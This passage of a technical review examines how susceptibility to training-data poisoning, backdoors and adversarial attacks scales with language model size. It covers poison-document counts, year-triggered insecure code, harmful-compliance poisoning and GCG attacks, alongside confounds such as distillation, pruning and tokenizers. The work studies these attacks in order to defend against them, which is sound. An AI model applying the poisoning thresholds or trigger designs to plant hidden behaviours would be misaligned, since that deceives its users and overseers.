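The table can't show why the number stays constant. Model size and the amount of clean text may both have no effect, or larger models may learn faster by just enough to offset the dilution.

To separate these possibilities, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double the usual number of tokens. The backdoor still worked about equally well with 250 or 500 documents. The two sizes can also be compared on nearly equal amounts of text, because the 600M model at double length processed about 24 billion tokens and the 2B model at half length about 20 billion.

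Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so the researchers could vary the amount of data much more. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of about 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their percentage. Their fitted formulas imply that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate by less than a fifth. They warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula, but any dilution in these runs was clearly small.

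Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data to a fixed number of poisoned examples can even strengthen the unwanted behaviour, so neither the number nor the percentage of poisoned examples alone determines the outcome.

Training length can also matter more for other kinds of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poisoned text with no backdoor lowers a model's general quality. In 774M models, the relationship between the percentage of poison and the loss of quality changed as training went on. It also changed with model size when models were compared at a matched stage of training.

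### Changing only the size

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran the opposite experiment, varying model size but not the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5B to 72B parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, and 0.5% to 2% of them were harmful, except in the clean sets used for comparison. At a given poisoning rate, models of all sizes therefore saw the same number and percentage of poisoned examples, and the same amount of clean data.

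Compared with Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, this poisoning is very heavy by percentage but very light by number of examples. The lowest percentage, 0.5%, is about 3,000 times the 13B model's 0.00016%, but it amounts to only 25 examples, a tenth of the 250 documents used in those runs.

The three poisoned sets taught models to comply with harmful requests, to show political bias, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Bowen and colleagues scored how much of the behaviour each model had learned. They then fitted one slope for all eight families and a separate starting level for each family.

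After five passes through the data, the slope of score against the logarithm of model size was 0.063 for harmful requests (p = 0.001), 0.040 for political bias (p = 0.022) and 0.024 for insecure code (p = 0.129). If the logarithm is natural, a slope of 0.063 means that a model ten times larger scores about 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

The Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend on harmful requests and political bias, with slopes of −0.063 and −0.141. Picking out the most unusual of eight families after seeing the results tends to exaggerate how unusual it is, because chance probably contributed to the difference. These slopes already include a correction for that, which pulls each family's estimate towards the average. Even with this correction, Bowen and colleagues put the probability that larger Gemma-2 models are less susceptible at 96% for harmful requests and over 99.9% for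 political bias, but only 64% for insecure code.

The eight families average three sizes each, so one odd model can reverse a family's slope. The 2B Gemma-2 model is more vulnerable than other models of similar size, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the Gemma-2 trend even if the larger Gemma-2 models are not unusually robust.

The slope for harmful requests may also partly measure ability, because specific and convincing answers score higher. Before fine-tuning, a model that refuses will score close to zero however capable it is. Once models stop refusing, the more capable ones can give more useful answers, which can make them appear to have learned more from the same poisoned examples.

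Several other studies found larger models more susceptible. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples gave a 3B model more than twice the error rate of a 770M one. Bowen and colleagues call that study's evidence mixed because an 11B model resisted a second attack better than the smaller models did. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that average attack success rose from 79% to 94% between the 0.5B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on the same 100 billion tokens with the same percentage of poison, and attack success again rose with size.

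Later training can change the direction of a trend with model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoning a fixed percentage of the pretraining data shifted base models' answers by similar amounts at every size. After instruction tuning, the 65M model kept about 40% of the shift, but the 1.3B model kept less than 15%.

### Four results that fit two explanations

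Souly and colleagues see no conflict between their constant number of poisoned documents and Bowen and colleagues' rising slope. If larger models are easier to poison and clean text dilutes the poison a little, the two effects could roughly cancel when model size and the amount of clean text increase together. Models trained at a single ratio of tokens to parameters can't confirm or refute this, as a short calculation shows.

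Let y be the number of poisoned documents a model needs before it learns a behaviour, N its size and D its number of training tokens. Suppose

log y = a + b × log N + d × log D

where b is the effect of size and d the effect of training length. If training length follows a rule within the family, then

log D = k + c × log N

With 20 tokens per parameter, c is 1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

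log y = (a + d × k) + (b + c × d) × log N

A regression on size can therefore estimate only the sum b + c × d. Every pair of b and d that gives the same sum fits equally well. More seeds, more test questions and more sizes at the same ratio make the estimate of the sum more precise but do not separate b from d. Adding log D to the regression doesn't help, because its correlation with log N is exactly 1, which makes the standard error infinite.

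Suppose four models, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, all need 200 poisoned documents. This could be because neither size nor training length matters (b and d are both zero), or because their effects cancel (b is −0.5 and d is 0.5). The last row of the table adds a fifth run at a different ratio of tokens to parameters.

| Size | Training tokens | Needed if neither matters | Multiplier for size | Multiplier for text | Needed if the effects cancel |
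|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20B | 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 4B | 80B | 200 | 1/2 | 2 | 200 |
| 16B | 320B | 200 | 1/4 | 4 | 200 |
| 64B | 1,280B | 200 | 1/8 | 8 | 200 |
| 1B | 320B | 200 | 1 | 4 | 800 |

Even perfect measurements of the first four rows couldn't distinguish the two explanations, but the fifth run can, because one explanation predicts 200 documents and the other 800. This run takes about 1/256 as much computation as the 64B model, measured by parameters times tokens. Training the 16B model on only 20 billion tokens would take the same amount of computation and work as well, with predictions of 200 and 50. Doubling the 1B model's training length would be a poor test, because the predictions would be 200 and 283, and noise between seeds might hide the difference.

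A researcher who only wants to forecast the result for a larger model at the same ratio doesn't need the fifth run, because both explanations predict 200 documents. The forecasts differ when the ratio changes, as it often does in released models. For a 64B model trained on ten times as much text, one explanation still predicts 200 documents and the other predicts about 630.

Souly and colleagues' runs at half and double length serve the same purpose as the fifth run. They cover only a fourfold range of training lengths, and at each length 100 documents failed and 250 worked. Those results alone are consistent with any d from about −0.66 to 0.66, including the invented value of 0.5. The training curves make 0.5 unlikely, because the number of documents needed would then double from the half-length runs to the double-length runs, yet the curves for 500 documents overlap. The fine-tuning runs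 also suggest a much smaller d, though fine-tuning a finished model may work differently from pretraining.

The same problem affects the standard formula for a model's loss, which Li and colleagues give as

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other two terms shrink as size and training length increase. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, both terms are powers of N. If α and β are equal, the two terms merge into one, and we cannot separate the benefit of size from the benefit of text using measurements at that ratio alone.

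If the exponents differ, the two terms can in principle be distinguished, but *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that the gap between the exponents is all that distinguishes them. With a gap of 0.05, one term changes relative to the other by just 26% over a hundredfold range of sizes, so even small measurement errors could hide the difference. Training models at several tokens-per-parameter ratios separates the terms regardless of the gap.

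## What else differs between the sizes of one released family

Besides varying training length with size, developers may train the smaller models to imitate a larger one (distillation) or make them by cutting parts out of a larger trained model (pruning). Post-training and parts of the architecture may also differ between sizes.

The table compares five families. Most details come from the developers' reports: *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026). The ratios for the two Qwen families assume that every size was trained on all of the text.

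| Family | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter, smallest to largest | Vocabulary | Part played by a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 12B | 300B at every size | 4,300 to 25 | About 50,000 | None |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | 18T for the series, no figures by size | 36,000 to 250 | 152,000 | Wrote some of the training text |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | 36T for the series | 60,000 to 1,100 | 152,000 | Taught the sizes up to 14B after pretraining |
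| Gemma-3, 1B to 27B | 2T, 4T, 12T and 14T | 2,000 to 520 | 262,000 | Taught during pretraining |
| Ministral-3, 3B to 14B | 1T to 3T after pruning | Not comparable, since the weights come from a 24B model | 131,000 | All sizes come from the 24B model and learned from it |

Llama 3.1 resembles Pythia on a larger scale. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1's training text has 15.6 trillion tokens and its vocabulary has 128,000 entries. If every size was trained on all of the text, the 8B model had 1,950 tokens per parameter and the 405B model had 39.

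A difference between sizes tilts a trend only if its effect is larger at one end. Suppose it multiplies the smallest model's result by g and leaves the largest model's result alone. The slope between the two ends, on logarithmic axes, then changes by

−ln g / ln(span)

If g is 0.9, the slope rises by 0.07 in Ministral-3, which has a span of 4.7, but by only 0.02 in Qwen2.5. The same g therefore changes the slope much more in a family with a narrow range of sizes.

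### Equal text or equal ratios

Biderman and colleagues built Pythia for comparisons between sizes. They trained every size on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer and batch size. They kept the design uniform even where they expected a choice to hurt the small models, but those models performed about as well as other models of their size.

Because the Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text, the smaller ones saw more tokens per parameter. The 70M model trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model on about 25, compared with the Chinchilla ratio of 20. If a behaviour appears only after long training relative to size, the small models could show it while the large ones do not.

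Training every size on the same text shows what a larger model would learn from the same data. It is less useful for forecasting the next model from a developer who will add text as well as parameters. In their poisoning experiments, Souly and colleagues instead kept the ratio of text to parameters constant. A developer can keep either the text or the ratio constant across sizes, but not both, so the trend in any family depends partly on this choice.

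Other settings also vary within Pythia. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, falls from 0.001 at 70M to 0.00012 at 12B. The 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model (16 versus 24), but its layers are twice as wide. These choices are sensible, but they mean that even in the most carefully controlled family, the models differ in more than size.

### Small models that learned from a large one

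Mistral made Ministral-3 from Mistral Small 3.1, a 24B model. It pruned this model to 14B by removing the layers that seemed to matter least and narrowing the rest, then trained the result to match the 24B model's output probabilities. It pruned the 14B model to 8B and the 8B model to 3B, training each to match the same 24B model.

The smallest model therefore has the longest training history, since its weights were trained as part of the 24B, 14B and 8B models before its own training began. A pruned model keeps some of what a larger model learned, so it isn't limited to what it could have learned from scratch at its own size.

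In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Ministral-3 had the flattest trend of the five families. Inheritance is one possible reason, because it could help the smallest model most. If it cut probe error by 15% at 3B and 5% at 14B, for example, an exponent of 0.20 would fall to 0.13. Because all three sizes were made in the same way, testing this explanation would require models of the same sizes trained from scratch on the same text.

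Results on ordinary benchmarks only partly support the idea. Liu and colleagues tested three model families on the same benchmarks, and the table shows how fast each family's error rate falls as model size increases. We calculated the exponents from the smallest and largest models listed.

| Family | Sizes compared | Mathematics (MATH) | Factual recall (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 | 3B and 14B | 0.14 | 0.32 |
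| Qwen3 | 4B and 14B | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-3 | 4B and 12B | 0.29 | 0.48 |

Ministral-3 is much the flattest on mathematics but only slightly flatter than Qwen3 on factual recall. The probes' truth dataset consists of short factual statements, so factual recall is probably the closer comparison. Gemma-3 also learned from a teacher during pretraining, yet it has the steepest trend in factual recall. (Its 12B model also saw three times as much text as its 4B model.)

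A researcher who wanted a fourth size might add the 24B parent. Its TriviaQA score of 79.3% continues the upward trend from the 14B model's 74.9%, but its MATH score of 55.8% is below even the 3B model's 60.1%. The choice of teacher may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues found that learning from an instruction-tuned version of the parent, instead of the base version, clearly improved mathematics and hardly changed factual recall.

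Models of different sizes benefit differently from the same teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained students and teachers from 143M to 12.6B parameters. A student's loss depended on its size, its training tokens and the teacher's loss. Better teachers helped up to a point, after which the student got worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect in pretraining, where Mistral Medium 3 was a worse teacher than the 24B parent despite being a stronger model. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a 3.8B teacher likewise produced a better student than an 8B one. When all sizes share one teacher, the gap in ability between teacher and student is widest for the smallest student.

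Pruning can also make a trend steeper. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested a public model that its developers had pruned by half and then distilled on about 94 billion tokens. The pruned model kept 49% of its parent's score on school mathematics and 34% on programming. The paper cautions that this result does not isolate the effect of pruning, because the model's data and later training also differed from those in the paper's controlled experiments. Still, pruned small models may do unusually badly on safety tests that need long written reasoning.

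A larger model can also influence a family by writing some of its training text. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested how well classifiers built from Pythia and Qwen2.5 resist attacks. Robustness differed less between sizes in Qwen2.5. They attribute this partly to the narrower range of Qwen2.5 sizes they tested, but they also suspect the training data, much of which larger models had written. If they are right, a flat trend in Qwen2.5 may be weak evidence about families trained mostly on human text.

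### Training after pretraining

After pretraining, the Qwen3 developers trained the models up to 14B to match the outputs of the 32B model or a 235B one, but they trained the larger models differently. A comparison from 8B to 32B therefore includes a change in training method as well as size. Hägele and colleagues' study of inconsistent errors included the 32B model, so part of their size trend could come from this change.

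The reasoning versions of Ministral-3 show a similar break between the 3B model and the larger ones. Standard fine-tuning made the 3B model repetitive and prone to endless answers, so Mistral trained it to match another model's outputs, a step the larger sizes did not need. A final stage of preference training then improved the 8B and 14B models on public chat benchmarks but not the 3B model, so the same training can have different effects at different sizes.

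Howe and colleagues found that larger size helped classifiers built from Qwen2.5 base models on some tasks but not on others. In the instruction-tuned versions, attacks that tried to get past refusals became steadily less successful as size increased. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each example of safety training. If so, the trend in the instruction-tuned models partly reflects how much each size learned from that training, and another developer's training method could change it.

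### Which parameters to count

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. One table of embeddings turns the input tokens into numbers, and a second turns the network's output into probabilities for the next token. Each table's size is the vocabulary size times the network's width, so the two tables can hold most of a very small model's parameters. The figures below are for Pythia.

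| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Share in the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19M | 73% |
| 160M | 85M | 47% |
| 410M | 302M | 25% |
| 2.8B | 2.5B | 9% |
| 12B | 11.3B | 4% |

From 70M to 160M, the total parameter count grows by a factor of 2.3, while the count for the rest of the network grows by a factor of 4.5. From 6.9B to 12B, both grow by a factor of about 1.75. A trend that is straight when plotted against one count therefore curves when plotted against the other, mostly among the small models.

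Suppose a score rises as a power of the non-embedding parameter count, with an exponent of 0.30. Plotted against total parameters, its log-log slope would be about 0.54 from 70M to 160M and 0.31 from 6.9B to 12B. A researcher might report that the trend is levelling off, when the bend comes only from counting the embeddings. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out in most analyses. The choice hardly matters for very large models. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the overhead of the embedding tables as negligible above 100B parameters.

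Some developers save parameters by using one embedding table for both input and output. Pythia has two tables at every size. Qwen2.5 shares one table up to 3B and has two from 7B. Qwen3 shares one up to 4B and has two from 8B, according to *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026), so Kumar and colleagues' comparison of 1.7B, 4B and 8B includes both designs. In Ministral-3, only the 3B model shares a table, a choice its developers made to stop the embeddings from dominating the parameter count.

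In Qwen2.5, the break coincides with a drop in the number of layers, from 36 in the 3B model to 28 in the 7B model. The 7B model was also the one whose probe error was above the family's line on the truth dataset. Its architecture or chance could explain this, and we can't tell which from a single 7B model.

For models that process images, the parameter count also depends on whether it includes the image encoder. All three Ministral-3 sizes use the same 410-million-parameter encoder, which equals about 14% of the 3B model's nominal size and 3% of the 14B model's. Including it therefore slightly reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest sizes.

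### Comparing losses across tokenizers

The vocabulary usually stays almost the same within a family. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 50,272 tokens for all nine sizes of OPT and either 151,936 or 152,064 for each size of Qwen2.5. Tokenizer differences are a bigger problem when researchers compare pretraining loss across families.

The usual loss is an average per token, and tokens from a larger vocabulary tend to be longer. A long token is harder to predict, but the model needs fewer of them to cover the same text. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes removes this difference:

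loss per byte = loss per token × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

The loss threshold of about 2.2 per token that Du and colleagues found would be different with another tokenizer. For Croatian text, *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) reports 0.314 tokens per character for Gemma-3's tokenizer and 0.242 for one made for Croatian. If two models, one with each tokenizer, predict the text equally well and the first has a loss of 2.2 per token, the second has a loss of 2.2 × 0.314 / 0.242, or about 2.85.

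Token counts have the same problem. Gemma-3 27B was trained on 14 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion, but they use different tokenizers, so these totals don't show which family was trained on more text. Loss per byte is comparable only when both models predict the same text, and even then, one model may have trained on more text like it.

### Adversarial training on eight Pythia sizes

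Even with a controlled family, a researcher can introduce a new difference between sizes. One example is Canale's other preregistered study, which reanalyzes Howe and colleagues' public data to examine how much computation it takes to make models of different sizes resistant to attack.

Howe and colleagues turned Pythia models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. Their main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to an email and adjusts them step by step until the classifier gets the answer wrong. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 training examples, added the attacked versions to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, some clean and some attacked.

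Canale measured how much computation a defence needed, including the search for attacks, before a stronger attack of 128 steps succeeded at most 10% of the time. As in the Qwen2.5 pilot, the model had to meet the target at two checkpoints in a row and lose no more than two points of accuracy, which Canale measured on clean emails. The data covered eight classifiers from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs of each.

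All 16 runs reached the target. The computation needed for the defence grew with model size with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). Every Pythia size trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining computation grows in proportion to model size, and the defence's share of it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The result narrowly counts as "scaling helps" under the rule used in the Qwen2.5 pilot, because the interval adjusted for all eight of the study's analyses ends at 0.89 and the cutoff is 0.9.

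But the training recipe changed with size. To spend similar amounts of computation on each model, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest only 5. Over each model's rounds, the attacks used in training grew from 8 steps to 64. If they grew evenly, then in the third round the smallest models trained against attacks of about 10 steps and the largest against attacks of 36. Canale thinks the slower increase probably raised the amount of computation the small models needed. If so, the true exponent would be higher than 0.60.

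The four smallest models all had 60 rounds, so the recipe can't affect the comparison between them. Their exponent is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The interval is wide because the sizes span only a factor of 16. It includes 0.60, but also negative exponents, which would mean that the cost falls with size.

If the changing recipe had pushed the exponent down, the estimate should have risen when that change was removed, but it fell. This is weak evidence against Canale's concern. The cost may also rise more steeply among larger models (p = 0.06), in which case the slope would be lower among the smallest sizes under any recipe.

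The other checks look reassuring, but they all reuse the same training runs, so they don't test the effect of the recipe. Stricter and looser targets, weaker test attacks and other changes to the analysis gave exponents from 0.45 to 0.61, and leaving out one size at a time gave 0.55 to 0.66. A better test would be to retrain the smallest models on the five-round schedule, which would take little computation. If their costs fell sharply, the recipe would explain part of the trend.

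The lowest of those exponents, 0.45, comes from leaving out the embeddings. The change is mostly arithmetic. Turning Pythia-14M into a classifier removes its output table and leaves 7.6 million parameters, so the table held about 6.4 million. The input table is the same size, which leaves only about 1.2 million parameters in the rest of the network. The span from the smallest classifier to the largest therefore grows from about 340 to about 2,100. The same increase in cost over this longer axis gives

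0.60 × ln 340 / ln 2,100 = 0.46

which is almost exactly Canale's figure. The lower exponent does not make the result more favourable. If pretraining computation still counts every parameter, a cost that kept pace with it would have an exponent of about 0.76 on the new axis instead of 1.

The exponent also depends on the defence method. When Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers against random tokens instead of GCG, no model reached the target.

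### Alternatives to parameter count

Canale recommends plotting results against training computation and a capability score as well as parameter count. The choice of axis can greatly change a forecast, as with the unsafe rates that Deniz and colleagues measured for Gemma-3. From the smallest of the family's four sizes to the largest, the number of training tokens doubled, then tripled, then grew by only a sixth. The unsafe rate rose most when the token count tripled and did not rise at the last step.

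The table shows fits of the same four rates against three axes, with training computation taken as parameters times tokens. It also shows forecasts of the rate for a hypothetical 270B model trained on two different amounts of text. None of these fits comes from the developers or from Deniz and colleagues.

| Horizontal axis | Exponent | R² | 270B model, 14T tokens | 270B model, 140T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
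| Parameters | 0.29 | 0.90 | 32% | 32% |
| Training tokens | 0.47 | 0.98 | 16% | 46% |
| Training computation | 0.18 | 0.94 | 24% | 37% |

Training tokens fit best, but four points are too few to choose between the axes. The logarithms of size and tokens have a correlation of 0.98 here, and differences in later training could explain the rates as well as either size or tokens. Anyone planning to enlarge the model without adding text would still need to know which axis is right, because the forecast could be 16% or 32% depending on the axis.

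Training computation combines size and text in one number, so a researcher who uses it assumes that ten times more parameters and ten times more text have the same effect on the behaviour. For a pruned and distilled model, the researcher must also decide whether to include the parent's computation. Computation is usually an estimate, and Howe and colleagues had to correct some of their Pythia charts by hand after finding a bug in the code that estimated it.

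Comparing models by pretraining loss works only if models with equal loss behave alike, whatever their size and data. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss had similar test scores when they were trained on the same text. This may not hold for distilled models, since in Ministral-3 the choice of teacher affected mathematics performance much more than factual recall. A single measure of loss on general text could easily miss such a difference.

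A capability score, such as the one Ren and colleagues built from 12 benchmarks, can place different families on one scale. This relies on the benchmarks measuring the ability that matters for the behaviour. Ministral-3 8B beats Gemma-3 12B on a test of broad knowledge by 79.3% to 76.6%, but loses on TriviaQA by 68.1% to 78.8%. Which of the two counts as more capable therefore depends on the benchmark.

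Benchmark scores also contain noise, and random error on the horizontal axis makes a fitted line flatter:

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + e)

Here V is the variance of true capability across the models, and e is the variance of the error. If e is a quarter of V, the fitted slope is on average about 80% of the true slope.

Developers choose a model's size and training text in advance, but they learn its loss and capability score only by training it. Using either measure to forecast a planned model's behaviour therefore requires two extrapolations, one from the model's size and training text to the measure and another from the measure to the behaviour.
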